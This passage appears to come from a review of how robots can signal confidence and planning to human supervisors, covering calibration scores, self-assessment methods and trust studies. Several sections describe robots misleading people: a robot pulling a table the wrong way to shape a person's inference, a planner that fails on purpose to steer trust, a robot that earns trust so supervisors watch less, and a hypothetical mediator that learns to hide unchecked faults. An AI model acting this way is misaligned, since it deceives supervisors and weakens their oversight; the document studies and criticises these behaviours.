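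Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. The robot began by pulling the table the wrong way. The simulated person inferred that the robot gave more weight to saving effort than to reaching the goal, and did more of the pushing. This reduced the robot's total penalty, which combined its effort with the table's final distance from the goal. It reduced the person's penalty too, so misleading someone does not always harm them. But when the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the trick could give the robot a larger penalty than pushing normally.

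Ten real people then used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with help from a virtual robot. When the robot deliberately unbalanced the pole at the start of a trial, people controlled the cart for more of the time, but the pole stayed upright for less time. They agreed less that the robot was trying to keep the pole upright (3.45 against 5.60 on a 7-point scale), although it was. They felt they understood its aims about as well as in the other trials, so they had been misled without realising it.

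Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on a robot's help. In a control room, the same behaviour could cause unnecessary takeovers. A badly chosen reward could be enough to produce the opposite behaviour. If developers rewarded a mediator robot for every plan that supervisors accepted, it could learn to look confident regardless of how good the plan was. None of these experiments tested that.

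### Reasoning that leaves things out

A mediator robot that runs on a language model could read out the reasoning the model writes before proposing a plan, but this helps the supervisor judge the plan only if the reasoning reflects how the model arrived at it. Cox and colleagues' chatbot showed "thinking" that played no part in producing its advice, and one version still raised people's scores for understanding and trust.

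Training could also teach a mediator robot to leave things out of the reasoning it reads aloud. Suppose its developers train it on supervisors' ratings, which are low whenever it admits that it has not checked a vehicle's battery. The robot could then raise its ratings either by learning to check the battery or by learning not to mention that it hasn't.

### Is it deception?

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot that acts thoughtful or sorry is deceiving anyone. On a narrow view, deception requires an intention to create a false belief. A robot head that says "hmm" has no such intention, though its designer may. On a broader view, a display is deceptive if it predictably gives people false beliefs, whatever anyone intended. Losey and Sadigh's table-pushing robot is a hard case for the narrow view. It pulled the table the wrong way because the person would draw a false conclusion from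 the movement, although nobody had told it to mislead.

The main reply to the charge of deception is that people need signals they can read. Takayama and colleagues reported near misses with robots that looked idle while they were planning, so a robot that shows nothing can also mislead people. A gesture copied from people can also be accurate, as when a robot glances away while its planning software is still running and supervisors know that this is what the glance means.

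Critics can answer that knowing how a signal works does not stop people from reacting to it as they would to a person. Some evidence supports this worry. In Komatsu and colleagues' coin game, students who had not noticed the robot's beeps still responded to them, and some of Karli and colleagues' participants obeyed a robot they had just corrected. A supervisor who knows that a sad face is only an animation might still find it harder to overrule the robot.

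A pondering cue can suggest both that the robot has something like a human mind and that its plan is not ready yet. Part of the disagreement is about which of these beliefs matters. If the plan really is not ready, the need for readable signals justifies the cue, even if some supervisors also conclude that the robot has a humanlike mind. That need does not justify a "hmm" that hides a lost connection, or a promise to do better when nobody is going to repair the fault. A confident face is likewise honest only if it depends on an estimate of the plan's chance of success, which robots can make in several ways.

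## How can the display be tied to what the robot knows?

A robot can simulate its plan many times, count how often the plan succeeds, and look confident only if it usually does. In online experiments, people who saw these kinds of estimates made better decisions, but people also followed estimates that the software had picked at random. The display therefore helps only if somebody checks the estimates against what happens.

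### From the plan to the face

Suppose a mediator robot proposes sending a drone to the north tower. For its face to carry useful information about the plan, four steps have to work:

| Step | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| The planning software estimates the plan's chance of success | Its model of the site leaves out the wind at the tower |
| Engineers compare past estimates with outcomes | They test only in calm weather |
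| Designers choose a few cues, each for a range of estimates | One "sure" face covers everything from 70 to 99 percent |
| Researchers test what supervisors infer from each cue | Supervisors take a look of doubt for a look of concentration |

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* describes a similar cycle, from the robot's self-assessment to the person's understanding of it.

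Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, warn that a robot, like a person, can be confident but incompetent. One check they recommend is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better.

Take the robot from the earlier example that looks 95 percent sure of every plan when only 70 percent are sound. Its score is

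0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.27

The robot would score 0.21 if it showed 70 percent for every plan, and 0.15 if it correctly showed 95 percent for the better half of its plans and 45 percent for the rest. The score improves both when the estimates are right on average and when they separate good plans from bad ones.

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich measure those two qualities separately in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*. They trained a second model to correct a robot's estimates of its own success. The second model corrected the averages as well as existing methods did, and it separated successes from failures very well even when the original estimates separated them poorly.

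### How a robot can assess itself

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a method by which a robot assesses its own competence at a task. It divides the assessment into five questions:

- Has the robot understood what the user wants?
- Does its model of the world match what it observes?
- Is its planning software good enough for this problem?
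- Is the plan likely to have an acceptable outcome?
- How have similar tasks gone in the past?

Israelsen and colleagues worked out in detail how to compute answers to the questions about planning software and outcomes. The other questions are harder to answer, especially whether the robot has understood the user. The answers also depend on each other, because a good predicted outcome means little if the robot's model of the world is wrong.

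To predict the outcome, the robot simulates the task many times and scores each run. The user sets the lowest acceptable score. Let U be the average amount by which runs beat that score, counting runs that miss it as zero, and L the average amount by which runs fall short, counting the others as zero. The robot's confidence is then

(U − L) / (U + L)

which runs from −1 to +1. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, print a formula that can't produce negative values, although their scale includes them. It seems to lack a logarithm, and with one it simplifies to the version above.

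In their experiment, a simulated robot gained 100 points for reaching its goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater, and lost 1 for each move. The lowest acceptable score was 0. If every run takes 20 moves and 80 of 100 runs reach the goal, the successful runs score 80 and the others −120. U is then 64, L is 24, and the robot's confidence is 0.45.

Conlon and colleagues labelled any score from 0.25 to 0.75 "good". With these scores, "good" covers success rates from about 71 to 91 percent. In the earlier example, a supervisor should check any plan that is less than 90 percent reliable, so they should nearly always check a plan labelled "good confidence", though few supervisors would guess that from the word.

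### Do these reports help operators?

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to take the simulated robot across a grid of obstacles, most of it hidden until the robot got close. Participants could steer, let the robot drive itself, or abandon the task. They lost part of a bonus for failing, abandoning the task, and every move they made by hand. Before some tasks, a line of text stated the robot's confidence, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some participants saw reports that came from simulations, while others saw reports that the software chose at random.

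Participants failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with none, though they also abandoned more tasks. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their test statistic gives an effect size of about 0.15, which is small. They also analysed 904 tasks as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

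The reports did not significantly raise questionnaire ratings of trust in the robot's capability (p = .06) or reliability (p = .25). How well the robot drove had a large effect on both.

Participants did more of the steering themselves after reports of "bad" or "very bad" than after "fair", "good" or "very good", and they tended to follow the reports whether or not these were accurate. There was no detectable difference in steering between "bad" and "very bad", or among the three higher labels. The five labels therefore worked more like two, which suggests a robot's face needs only a few clearly different expressions.

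One of the experiment's own estimates may also have been faulty. Some participants had a robot that made about half its moves at random, but the paper describes simulations in which the robot always followed its plan. If the simulations did leave out the random moves, even the "informed" reports for that robot were too confident.

In an earlier experiment with FaMSeC, which Israelsen and colleagues summarise, the task was closer to approving a plan. The 255 online participants decided whether to authorise or cancel deliveries by a simulated vehicle that a pursuer might catch. They received a large penalty for approving a delivery that ended in capture and a small one for cancelling. Those who saw reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the planning software completed more deliveries than the other groups and trusted the software slightly more.

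*'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) was another online navigation study from the Colorado group. This time the group reported that trust and performance increased, and that participants made better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive.

An estimate made before the task can go out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) had a robot compare its position every second with what its simulations had predicted. If the position was surprising enough, the robot ran new simulations. In tests on a simulated robot, each comparison took about 0.003 seconds and each new set of simulations about 46 seconds.

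In ten demonstrations with a physical wheeled robot, the researchers put a box in its path. The robot stopped, ran its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". After the supervisor steered it round the box and handed control back, it reported "very good confidence". The supervisor was Conlon, who knew how the system worked, so the demonstrations don't show whether it would help anyone else. A mediator robot could honestly look thoughtful while running such simulations, but a 46-second delay is long during a fire.

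### Plans written by language models

A language model can write a plan without simulating it. To estimate how likely the plan is to work, developers could run it in a simulator or prompt the model for a confidence rating. Either way, they would need to compare the estimates with outcomes, and repeat the comparison whenever they changed the model.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) is a benchmark for a more basic skill, a robot agent's ability to hold back when it can't do what someone asks. When told to pick up the warm cup, for example, the robot should reply that it can't tell from the image which cup is warm. It should also object if told to both put a book on a shelf and keep it on the table.

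A mediator robot's display of confidence is informative only if the robot can recognize when a plan depends on something it can't see, since it should show no confidence in such a plan. But a robot that turns down impossible tasks may still be unable to tell a plan with a 70 percent chance of success from one with a 95 percent chance.

### Showing what the robot does when it matters

A robot can show how it would act in the few situations where its choice matters most, instead of showing general confidence. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call these situations critical states. A car can drift slightly on an empty road without harm, but it has to brake if the car in front does.

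The robot's software estimates the total future reward from each action it could take. A situation is critical if

value of the best action − average value of all actions > a chosen threshold

If three actions are worth 10, 9 and 8, the best is only 1 above their average. If they are worth 10, −20 and −20, the best is 20 above the average, so it matters more that the robot chooses correctly.

In an online study, Huang and colleagues showed 60 people two versions of self-driving software on a simulated highway. The better one crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640. Some participants saw each version in ten critical situations, while others saw it in random situations or watched a minute of driving. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in situations shown in pictures.

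Only participants who had seen the critical situations were significantly more likely to take control from the worse version than from the better one. They also tended to trust the worse version less, but this difference was not significant. They were less willing than the other groups to take control from either version, which is worrying because the worse one mishandled some simple traffic.

The software also uses its own estimates to pick the critical situations, so it will leave out any danger those estimates miss. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, 72 people judged software that played the video game Pong. Their trust fell sharply when they saw it make a wrong move, but not significantly when an important situation was missing from the examples. A supervisor could benefit from seeing, before a shift, what each drone does when it loses contact or runs low on power, but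 someone who knows the site should choose some of the cases.

### Moving to show what the robot can't do

In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) wanted a stuck robot to show both what it is trying to do and why it can't. If a cup is too heavy, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining to lift it. The rest of its body copies the movement its hand would have made.

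Software finds this movement by giving each part of the body a score for how well it matches the hand's intended movement:

match = distance the part moves × distance the hand should have moved × (cos θ)ᵏ

θ is the angle between the two movements. A higher k makes direction matter more. With k = 3, the value Kwon and colleagues used in their studies, a movement 60 degrees off counts for an eighth as much as one in the right direction, instead of half as much. The software looks for a smooth, collision-free movement with a high total match, which takes from half a second to a few seconds.

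The researchers showed 120 people online videos of a simulated PR2 robot failing at one of five tasks, such as opening a locked cabinet. Of those who saw the new movements, 95 percent identified the robot's goal, compared with 60 percent of those who saw it repeat the failed action. The first group was also better at identifying the cause of the failure. When participants compared the two robots, they rated the one with the new movements as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it.

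Both robots failed, but a robot that makes its limits clear is easier to depend on, so its higher ratings may be reasonable. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict which other tasks the robot would fail at. The method also covers only tasks in which the robot can't move its hand where the task requires, so a drone, for example, can't use it to show that its battery is low.

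### A robot that fails on purpose

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner that estimates a person's trust from their actions and uses the estimate to choose what the robot does. In the paper's task, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in. The team earns 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely, loses 9 if the robot drops it, and gets nothing if the person moves it.

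In the model, a person who thinks the robot will succeed with probability b lets it continue with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(b × gain − (1 − b) × loss)))

and b rises with trust. For the glass, someone who thinks the robot has a 90 percent chance lets it continue about 86 percent of the time. At 70 percent, that falls to about 35 percent. A dropped bottle costs nothing, so people have little reason to step in.

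Chen and colleagues compared a planner that took trust into account with one that ignored it. The trust-aware planner moved the bottles first, to build trust, and left the glass until last, while the other began with the glass. They tested both with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a physical robot. With the trust-aware planner, people stepped in to save the glass 31 percent less often online and 71 percent less often in person. The robot never failed in these experiments, so stepping in was always a mistake. Average trust on the questionnaire did not differ significantly between the planners.

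Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90 percent of the time. It could also fail on purpose, and a bottle was now worth only 0.3 points. The planner had the robot reach for the can first, to test whether the person would step in. If the person didn't, the planner treated this as a sign of high trust and made the robot fail with the bottles on purpose, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. Maximising trust was therefore not best for the team in the simulation, but no real person saw the robot fail on purpose.

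### Is this manipulation too?

Like Losey and Sadigh's table-pushing robot, this planner chooses actions based on what a person will conclude from them. One argument for doing so is that every action a robot takes affects trust, and a robot that doesn't account for this may leave someone trusting it too much. Another is that people also prove themselves on easy jobs before they take on hard ones.

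But moving a bottle safely is weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass, and a robot that drops glasses could build trust by moving bottles too. Failing on purpose is worse, because it leads the person to the right judgment about the glass by misleading them about how well the robot handles bottles. It also falsifies the failure record that a supervisor needs to judge the robot.

A spoken warning would avoid this. If the robot said it would probably drop the glass, and the person moved it, the team could earn up to 2.9 points, 2 for the can and 0.9 for the bottles. Chen and colleagues had the robot fail on purpose partly because their robot arm couldn't talk, but a mediator robot can. Staged failures might still be useful in training if supervisors know that some will be staged.

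In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) model a robot that begins with plans the supervisor expects, or explains the surprising ones. As trust grows, the supervisor watches less, and the robot can switch to plans that take less effort but that the supervisor might have stopped. This works if the robot's model of the task is correct, as Zahedi and colleagues assume. If the model is wrong, someone in the control room needs to catch the robot's mistakes, but the robot has already persuaded the supervisor to watch less.

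### A test that a buyer could run

A buyer can test a confidence display without knowing how the planner works. They decide in advance how many plans to include and what counts as success, then log the outcome of every plan the robot shows as "sure".

If none of n plans fails, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Supporting a failure rate below 5 percent therefore takes about 60 plans without a failure. A robot that failed 5 percent of the time would have only a 4.6 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of completing all 60.

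If the buyer wants to allow for one failure, the trial needs 93 plans. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 plans without a failure. A good robot can also fail a short trial, since one that fails on 2 percent of plans has only a 30 percent chance of 60 successes in a row.

The calculation assumes that the trial plans resemble those the robot will make in use, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Sixty inspections on the same calm day would be little evidence of how well the robot plans in a storm. If the supervisor refuses or interrupts a plan, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The buyer could run those plans in a simulator, or use a trial site where the robot can safely carry out every plan.

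The buyer should log the "unsure" plans too. If they succeed just as often, the display doesn't help the supervisor choose.

The next step is to test how supervisors interpret the display. Researchers can ask them how many of 100 plans with a given cue would succeed, and compare their estimates with the success rate in the log. Supervisors can then accept or refuse plans shown with the real cues, with no cues, and with cues in random order, while researchers count the decisions on sound and faulty plans separately. If supervisors follow the random cues as readily as the real ones, as people tended to in the study by Conlon and colleagues, they will depend entirely on the display being accurate.

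Bets are another way to measure what people expect of a robot. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. A person controlled the arm remotely, but participants weren't told. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. Violette and colleagues counted the rating as positive if they bet on the robot and negative if they bet on the coin.

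| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

The differences between these failures narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = .068). If they are real, they are a problem for plan approval, because people were most forgiving when the robot smoothly did the wrong thing, which is the kind of error a supervisor is supposed to catch. In the thermos video, 42 percent of participants thought the robot had succeeded. After two further videos in which the robot succeeded, 95 percent of all participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3, even though it had not apologized.

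A bet against a coin shows only whether someone thinks the robot has a better than even chance of success. The rest of the score comes from the confidence rating, which had no money staked on it. For a supervisor who should check any plan with less than a 90 percent chance of success, researchers could replace the coin with a lottery that wins 90 percent of the time. Supervisors who still bet on the robot whenever it looks sure are assuming that its plans then succeed at least 90 percent of the time, and researchers can check this against the log.
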